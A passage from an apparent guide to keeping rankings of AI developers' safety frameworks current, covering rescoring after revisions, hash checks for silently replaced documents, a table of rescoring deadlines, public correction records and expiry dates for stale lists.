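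A list-maker who changes the criteria can score one edition under both the old and new sets. Suppose a developer scored 58 last year, and this year scores 60 under the old criteria and 45 under the new ones. Its practices have improved slightly, but publishing only the 58 and the 45 would make them look much worse than last year. If scoring everything twice is too much work, the list-maker can publish a separate average for the criteria and companies that appear in both editions.

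### A maintenance procedure

Keeping a list up to date requires archived copies of the documents behind the scores, because developers sometimes replace or withdraw them. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta made two material changes to version 1.1 of its framework in this way, including one to the scope of the whole framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check what it changed.

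A list-maker can detect such replacements by downloading each file once a month and comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, with the hash of the saved copy. If the hashes differ, the file has changed. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a Policy Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

When a document changes, the list-maker should compare the full texts of the old and new versions. The developer's summary can help find the changes but should never be the only evidence. The comparison should also cover related documents, because a commitment removed from one may have moved to another. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promises about security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, but its compliance framework contains a weaker form of them.

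The work needed to update a list depends on how much a developer has revised its framework. Anthropic changed only five commitments between versions 3.0 and 3.1, so a scorer who had saved the passage supporting each score could update the list in an afternoon. It changed so much between versions 2.2 and 3.0 that scoring the whole framework again would be safer.

Stating in advance which events require a new score keeps a list-maker from reviewing some developers more readily than others. The deadlines below are suggestions.

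| Event | What to score again | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A developer revises its framework, or replaces the file under the same label | Criteria whose supporting passages changed, and criteria on which the old text scored zero | One month |
| A developer releases a new flagship model | Criteria on practices and test results | One month, with no score carried over from the old model |
| A developer changes a model's safeguards or who can use it | The entry for that model | One week |
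| A victim, court or outside investigator confirms a serious incident | The incident criterion, and any practice that the incident calls into question | A notice within one week and a new score within one month |
| Someone finds a mistake in the list | The affected score | As soon as the list-maker has confirmed it |

Each score should be listed with the version of the document, the model it covers and the evidence cut-off date. When a developer revises the document, the old score should carry a note such as "Version 3.0 has replaced the version scored here" until the new score is ready. Zhu likewise advises researchers to state the version they scored and to score again after a revision. An excluded company should not have to wait for the next edition if a revision removes the reason for its exclusion.

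Corrections need a public record of the old score, the new score, the date and the reason. Zhu keeps a similar file for the study's data. A public record also helps people who copied the list find errors in their copies. For example, NDTV reported that DeepSeek ranked fifth and Z.ai eighth in the summer 2026 index, but the institute's table has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. A buyer who relied on the article could have rejected the wrong company.

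A list-maker who can no longer keep a list up to date should withdraw it. AI Lab Watch's notice that nobody maintains it is much better than silence, but people can still copy its scores without the notice. It is safer to give every list an expiry date, such as one month after the next edition is due. If nobody has updated the list by then, the list-maker should move the scores to an archive, with the date on every page, and tell funds and purchasers to stop using them to approve or exclude anyone.
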